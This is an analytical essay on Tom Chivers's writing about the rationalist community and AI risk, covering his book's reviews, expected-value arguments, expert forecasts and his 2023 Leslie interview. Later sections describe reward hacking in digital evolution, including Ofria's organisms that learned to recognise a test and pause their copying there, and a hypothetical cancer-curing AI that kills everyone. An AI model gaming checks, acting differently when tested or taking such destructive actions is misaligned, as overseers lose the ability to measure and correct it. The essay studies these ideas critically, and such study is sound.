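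Chivers quotes the hostile blogger, but he calls the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet" and says the bloggers picked it up "weirdly". He then explains Alexander's case. Apart from the insults, readers learn less about why some feminists objected than about the defence.

He explains the far-right visitors in much the same way. Rationalists would argue politely with neoreactionaries, who reject democracy and equality, when other sites would have banned them, so more of them came. Aaronson finds this persuasive and points out that many rationalists support open borders and that Alexander and Yudkowsky strongly condemned Donald Trump. The explanation shows how such people could gather there without the hosts sharing their views. It doesn't settle whether the hosts should have kept letting them in, because a polite forum can win an extremist new readers whatever its owners believe.

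A LessWrong reader counted six pages on feminism and five on neoreaction, and thought these chapters "basically sensible". In *Discussion Thread*, the reader described them as "the sort of defense that Scott Alexander would give".

### Reviews, and whether he was too close

Aaronson called the book a triumph. He valued it because Chivers asked whether the rationalists' ideas were true, while other outsiders had judged how quirky or offensive they were. He expected the main criticism to be that Chivers understood and liked the rationalists so well that he must secretly be one. Aaronson replied that Chivers kept challenging the people he met, often with objections that would have refuted their views if correct. But Aaronson had grown close to the community partly because its members stood by him over the 2014 comment, and the book takes his side in that dispute.

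Other favourable reviewers also had ties to the community. Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, called the book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical", and said that he shared the worry about AI and often quoted Yudkowsky in his talks. McCluskey called it a sympathetic portrayal by a "quasi-outsider". He objected to Chivers's description of the rationalists as thoroughgoing utilitarians, who judge every act by the total wellbeing it produces, because most leading rationalists avoid committing to such a specific theory. These reviewers were well placed to catch mistakes about what rationalists believe, but less likely to notice if Chivers had been too kind.

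Newspaper reviews were more mixed. Poole found the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed that machines should infer what people want by watching them. Poole called the rationalists cultists, but he thought the risk deserved attention, as an unlikely asteroid strike would. He was sceptical partly because he thought AI was good at little more than chess and reading medical scans, a description that was harsh in 2019 and soon out of date. In India's Business Standard, Ajit Balakrishnan recommended the book to anyone who lies awake worrying about red-eyed robots enslaving humanity, though Chivers was trying to dispel more or less that picture of AI risk.

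Chivers told Greenberg that he was "rationalist sympathetic" but not a rationalist, and that he saw his job as translating "the good bits for the rest of the world". He said that the community had welcomed him in somewhat because he hadn't done a hatchet job, and that he had made friends there. The friendships mostly came after the book, so they can't have influenced it much, but he was already an enthusiastic reader of Yudkowsky and Alexander when he started it.

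The charge of partiality is weakest against the chapters on AI. Chivers sets out objections from people who know the field, and readers can follow the argument and reject any step without having to trust him. The charge is stronger against "The Dark Sides", where readers depend on him to choose which critics to quote and how much space to give them. Even so, he gave readers enough information to disagree with him. The hosts of the podcast The Content Mines called the book "really fantastic", and in the same sentence described the community as having grown into "a modern techno-fascist movement", a far harsher judgement than his.

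## What has he said about AI risk since, and does his reasoning hold?

In *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Chivers concluded that the danger from AI was too likely to ignore, but he gave no number. In later articles and interviews he gave numbers, mostly other people's, which makes his reasoning easier to check.

### Worms and expected value

In "What worms can teach us about the AI apocalypse", an UnHerd article from August, Chivers (2020) explained why many effective altruists think AI is the best use of their money. The argument relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In his simplest example, you win £2 if a coin lands heads and lose £1 if it lands tails, so the bet is worth half of £2 minus half of £1, or 50p a throw on average.

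Charities face a similar bet with mass deworming, which means giving every child in a school a pill against intestinal worms without first checking who is infected. In the late 1990s the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer treated all the children in 50 of the 75 Kenyan schools they studied, for $3.50 a pupil. Absences fell by a quarter, and a decade later the treated children were earning about 15% more than the others. Two epidemiologists reanalysed the data and found errors in the code, and the apparent benefit to neighbouring schools disappeared. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, found little sign that mass deworming works.

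GiveWell, which recommends charities, assumes that the true benefit of deworming is a hundredth of what Miguel and Kremer found. It still recommends the treatment because the pills are so cheap. Suppose the study implied that $3.50 of treatment added $1,000 to a child's lifetime earnings. A hundredth of that is $10, almost three times the cost.

Chivers then discusses human extinction. Bostrom calculates that the universe could support 10^58 future human lives. If there is one chance in ten billion that he is right, the expected number is still 10^48. A donation that cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10^36 lives on average. GiveWell estimated at the time that $2,300 spent on mosquito nets would save one child.

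The two cases differ because GiveWell divides a measured effect of deworming by a hundred. Nobody has measured how much a donation reduces the risk from AI, so there is no figure to discount. Donations could also do harm in both cases. A researcher told Chivers that treating whole schools could breed drug-resistant worms, in which case deworming might do more harm than good. Research meant to make AI safer could help companies build more powerful AI sooner. Multiplying the effect by 10^58 doesn't help donors who can't tell whether they are raising or lowering the risk.

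Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast stakes can also justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger promises to save 10^58 lives in exchange for your wallet. Even if there is only one chance in 10^40 that he can do it, the expected gain is 10^18 lives, so by this reasoning you should hand it over. In 2023, a listener made a similar complaint in a comment on the website of Chivers's podcast, The Studies Show, comparing the case for worrying about AI to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The listener suspected that the hosts would be very sceptical of anyone who promoted psychedelics or breastfeeding on the same grounds.

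Chivers can make his case without the tiny probabilities, though. He presents the 10^58 argument as the view of much of the effective altruism movement and admits that such reasoning can lead to "some very strange places". His own instinct is that AI is "a reasonably likely way that we could blow ourselves up". A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive would mean 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. Nobody would give the stranger's claim a 1% chance, so this is a good answer to the objection, but only if the risk from AI really is that high.

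### Where the odds come from

In a June UnHerd article, Chivers (2021) cited surveys from 2014 and 2016 in which AI researchers saw about a one in six chance that human-level AI, when it came, would bring existential catastrophe. He was "faintly sceptical" of the result, because only about a third of the researchers had replied and they might not have been typical. But even if the result was ten times too high, he wrote, AI experts still put the chance that AI would devastate the world in his children's lifetimes above 1%.

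The arithmetic is correct. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7%, and multiplying that by the 90% chance the researchers gave of human-level AI by 2075 brings it down to 1.5%. The low response rate can't account for the result. If one in six was the average answer, and everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, the average for the whole group would still be about 5.6%.

It is less clear that AI researchers can estimate such a thing at all. One of the podcast's listeners asked what a survey of economists would have been worth in 1798, when Thomas Malthus had just predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. Chivers himself had reported a large expert error in "Did anyone predict coronavirus?" (Chivers, 2020). In mid-March, 18 virologists and epidemiologists predicted how many confirmed Covid cases the United States would have by 29 March. Their average guess was 20,000,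 and the answer was 122,653, even though they were forecasting less than two weeks ahead, about a disease that doctors were already counting. This suggests that allowing for a tenfold error in AI researchers' estimates may not be enough, though it is no reason to think that they exaggerate, since the Covid forecasters were too optimistic.

In the same article Chivers praised superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in the political scientist Philip Tetlock's tests of prediction. In a forecasting tournament whose results a listener posted on The Studies Show's website, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3.9%. The two groups barely changed their estimates after reading each other's reasons. The forecasters whose methods Chivers most admires therefore put the risk well below his 1%. A 0.38% chance is hard to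 describe as "reasonably likely", though it is worth spending money to reduce, because it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

The policies Chivers supported in 2021 were cheap enough to make sense at either figure. They came from a report that the philosopher Toby Ord co-wrote for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Under these policies the British government would appoint a chief risk officer, fund AI safety research, and keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. All the report's proposals together would cost less than £50m a year, and Chivers put the pandemic's cost to Britain at about £300bn, or 6,000 times as much. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a similar disaster by one in 6,000.

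### The rationalists and Covid

Chivers thinks the rationalists were right about Covid, which might lead readers to trust them more on AI. In his April 2020 article he wrote that blogs such as Slate Star Codex and Put A Num On It had told readers it was fine to stockpile, and that masks might help, "weeks before the rest of us". By his account they claimed only that a disaster might happen and that people should prepare. He thought the media and governments were worse at this because someone who warns of a 10% chance will look foolish nine times out of ten.

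Chivers was hard on himself about his first article on the virus, published in January, whose headline, "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death", committed him to almost nothing. To do better, he ended the April article with three predictions, each at 65% confidence. One was that Britain would have fewer than 50,000 confirmed Covid deaths by April 2021, but the country had passed that number by the time UnHerd reran the article on 28 December. One miss at 65% confidence doesn't reflect badly on him, and the prediction was at least specific enough to be proved wrong.

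He conceded that he might be picking out the bloggers who had been right and forgetting the others, but said that he had watched the arguments in real time. The dates partly support him. Put A Num On It published its best-known call to prepare on 27 February, more than three weeks before Britain's lockdown but two days after America's Centers for Disease Control warned that disruption to daily life might be severe. The bloggers were still ahead of most British journalists, which is some evidence of good judgement. But it is little evidence that they are right about AI, because in February 2020 anyone could look at what the virus had already done in Wuhan.

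Chivers also defended Scott Alexander in June 2020, when the New York Times was preparing an article about Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. "Scott Alexander" was a pseudonym, and Alexander deleted the blog in protest because the paper's editors insisted on printing his real name. In UnHerd, Chivers argued that naming him served no public interest. A hostile reader had already phoned the clinic where Alexander worked, posing as a patient, to try to get him fired. Chivers said he was a huge fan, and admitted that he had once worked out the name from clues on the blog.

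His argument about the name is sound, since a newspaper can describe a blog without giving its author's real name. He was less careful in defending Alexander and his readers against charges of racism and sexism. He wrote that the charges were false, or relied on definitions that "95% or more of the population" would reject, but gave no source for that figure. He was convinced that the reporter wasn't planning a hatchet job, and had encouraged other people to talk to the reporter. Alexander later moved to the newsletter platform Substack and revealed his name. The Times then published its article, which Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* called misleading.

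### The Leslie interview

At the end of March 2023, about a thousand people, many of them AI experts, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. That week, Leslie (2023) asked Chivers in *A.I. risk for dummies* how likely experts thought a catastrophe was. Chivers began with Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about AI's progress, who had said that even a 1% chance deserved attention. Alexander's estimate was 33%, and Yudkowsky thought humanity had already lost. AI researchers in general said between 5% and 15%, though Chivers warned that some might be including outcomes short of extinction. He had been less cautious in 2021, when he took "existential catastrophe" to mean "everybody dead".

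Leslie then asked why an AI would want to destroy anyone. Chivers said the fear was of competence rather than malice. In his example, people tell a very capable AI to rid the world of cancer. It works out that medicine is hard, that hacking into nuclear missile silos is easy, and that killing everyone would leave no cancer cells. Chivers called the example silly, but it makes the same point as the paperclips in his book.

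As evidence that this happens in practice, he described a study of simulated evolution, in which a computer copies programs with small random changes and keeps the ones that score best. One program had to travel from point A to point B, and instead of learning to walk, it became a tall tower with weights on top and fell over towards point B. He also repeated his book's example of the noughts and crosses program that made its opponents crash.

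The study is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), and Chivers gets its main point right but several details wrong. The falling creatures come from work that Karl Sims published in 1994. Sims scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, not on reaching a point B, so they could fall in any direction. The weights on top may come from a later experiment by Peter Krcah, who wanted creatures to jump. His creatures grew a few large blocks on a long thin pole and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air and scored as a jump. The noughts and crosses program was an entry in a 1997 student competition. Chivers told Leslie that it had played outside a board of "hundreds of squares", but the board was infinite.

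None of this matters much to his argument. It matters more that he spoke of "the researchers" and what they found, as if the paper described a single experiment. Lehman and colleagues asked people in the field for surprising stories and printed 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Chivers had correctly described the paper in 2021 as a series of anecdotes. Such a collection shows that programs can exploit a badly chosen target, but not how often they do. Chivers himself has often warned readers about this kind of selection, in which results reach them only because they are surprising.

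The researchers also prevented many of the tricks by changing the scoring or fixing the simulator. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known cases of this behaviour as typically benign. To argue from these cases to extinction, Chivers has to add that a much more capable system would do the same thing with real power, and that people would be unable to correct it in time.

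He left out an anecdote that would have supported his argument better. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation he paused the simulation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms eventually sped up anyway, because they had evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria made the test look like the normal environment, they evolved to sometimes do the tasks that sped them up and sometimes not, which let some of them pass. The organisms couldn't plan or deceive, but selection still produced behaviour that defeated the test.

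### Does an AI care only about its reward?

Chivers also told Leslie why a clever AI wouldn't realise that nobody wanted the missiles. "What it cares about is what maximises the number in its brain," he said. He meant the reward, the score that developers use to train many AI systems.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains how that training works. Developers reward a system's behaviour, either directly or with a program that scores it, and the training searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. The paper describes two ways such a system could end up with the wrong aims. The developers may reward the wrong thing, or the system may learn a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in other situations.

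In the second case the system isn't pursuing the reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner made a broader version of this point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever led to it during training, but that this doesn't make reward the system's goal. In his test, a system whose task is to eat pizza must choose between the reward without the pizza and the pizza without the reward. A true "reward optimizer" would reliably choose the reward. Nobody offered the falling creatures such a choice, and finding an easy way to score doesn't show that the score was their goal.

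Chivers's own analogy supports Turner. He told Leslie that evolution "wants" people to pass on their genes, but that people care about sex and ice cream, which only roughly track that aim. By the same reasoning, a trained AI might end up caring about something other than the number its developers used to train it.

This doesn't make AI safe, because a system that has learned some unknown goal could be as dangerous as one that pursues a high score. But it weakens the cancer example, in which Chivers predicts what the AI will do from the literal wording of its target. Many developers now train a second AI to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its predictions as the reward. A plan to bomb the patients would get a very low rating. A more likely failure is that the system learns to produce work that looks good to raters, whether or not it is good.

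### Is AI a bigger threat than climate change?

Leslie suggested that AI was a bigger existential threat than climate change, and that people were wrong to pay more attention to climate change. "I think that's right," Chivers said. On his reading of mainstream climate science, warming will make the world much worse than it would otherwise be, but the typical person in 2100 will still be better off than the typical person in 2000. An AI could kill everyone because it could hunt down the survivors.

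He compares the most likely outcome of climate change with the worst outcome of AI. Most AI researchers also expected no catastrophe, according to the estimates he had just given. A fair comparison would use the worst outcomes for both, but he mentioned the chance of runaway warming without estimating it. He is probably still right about extinction, since warming is not an agent that can pursue people. But that doesn't mean AI deserves more attention overall, because climate change is already doing harm, and how much attention each problem should get also depends on how much good the extra effort would do.

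### How the forecasts have aged

Chivers told Leslie that AI researchers had given even odds of human-level AI by 2065, but that since ChatGPT they were talking about 20 or 30 years. In 2021 he had put the date for even odds at 2050, based on the 2014 and 2016 surveys, so the answer depended heavily on which survey he used. He also quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's estimate of between five and 500 years, and said it now felt "closer to 5 than 500".

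That remark has held up better than the surveys. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described "breathtaking leaps" over the previous year in AI's autonomy, its hacking ability and its capacity to speed up AI research. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That estimate implies at least a 10% chance of AI capable of causing extinction by 2036, almost thirty years before 2065. Hubinger is one person, and some dismissed his post as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. But 2065 now looks much too late a date for even odds.

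Chivers's own views from these years are hard to find. He argued the case for worry in The Studies Show's *The AI apocalypse debate* (September 2023), and linked in the notes to a Nature editorial that called AI doomsday a distraction. When he and Ritchie returned to the subject of apocalypse in The Studies Show's *The apocalypse* (2024), they discussed supervolcanoes and "mirror life", a technology that a group of scientists wanted nobody ever to develop. His Semafor newsletter, Flagship, covers AI risk. Its item *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", but it has no byline, so it isn't evidence of what Chivers thinks.
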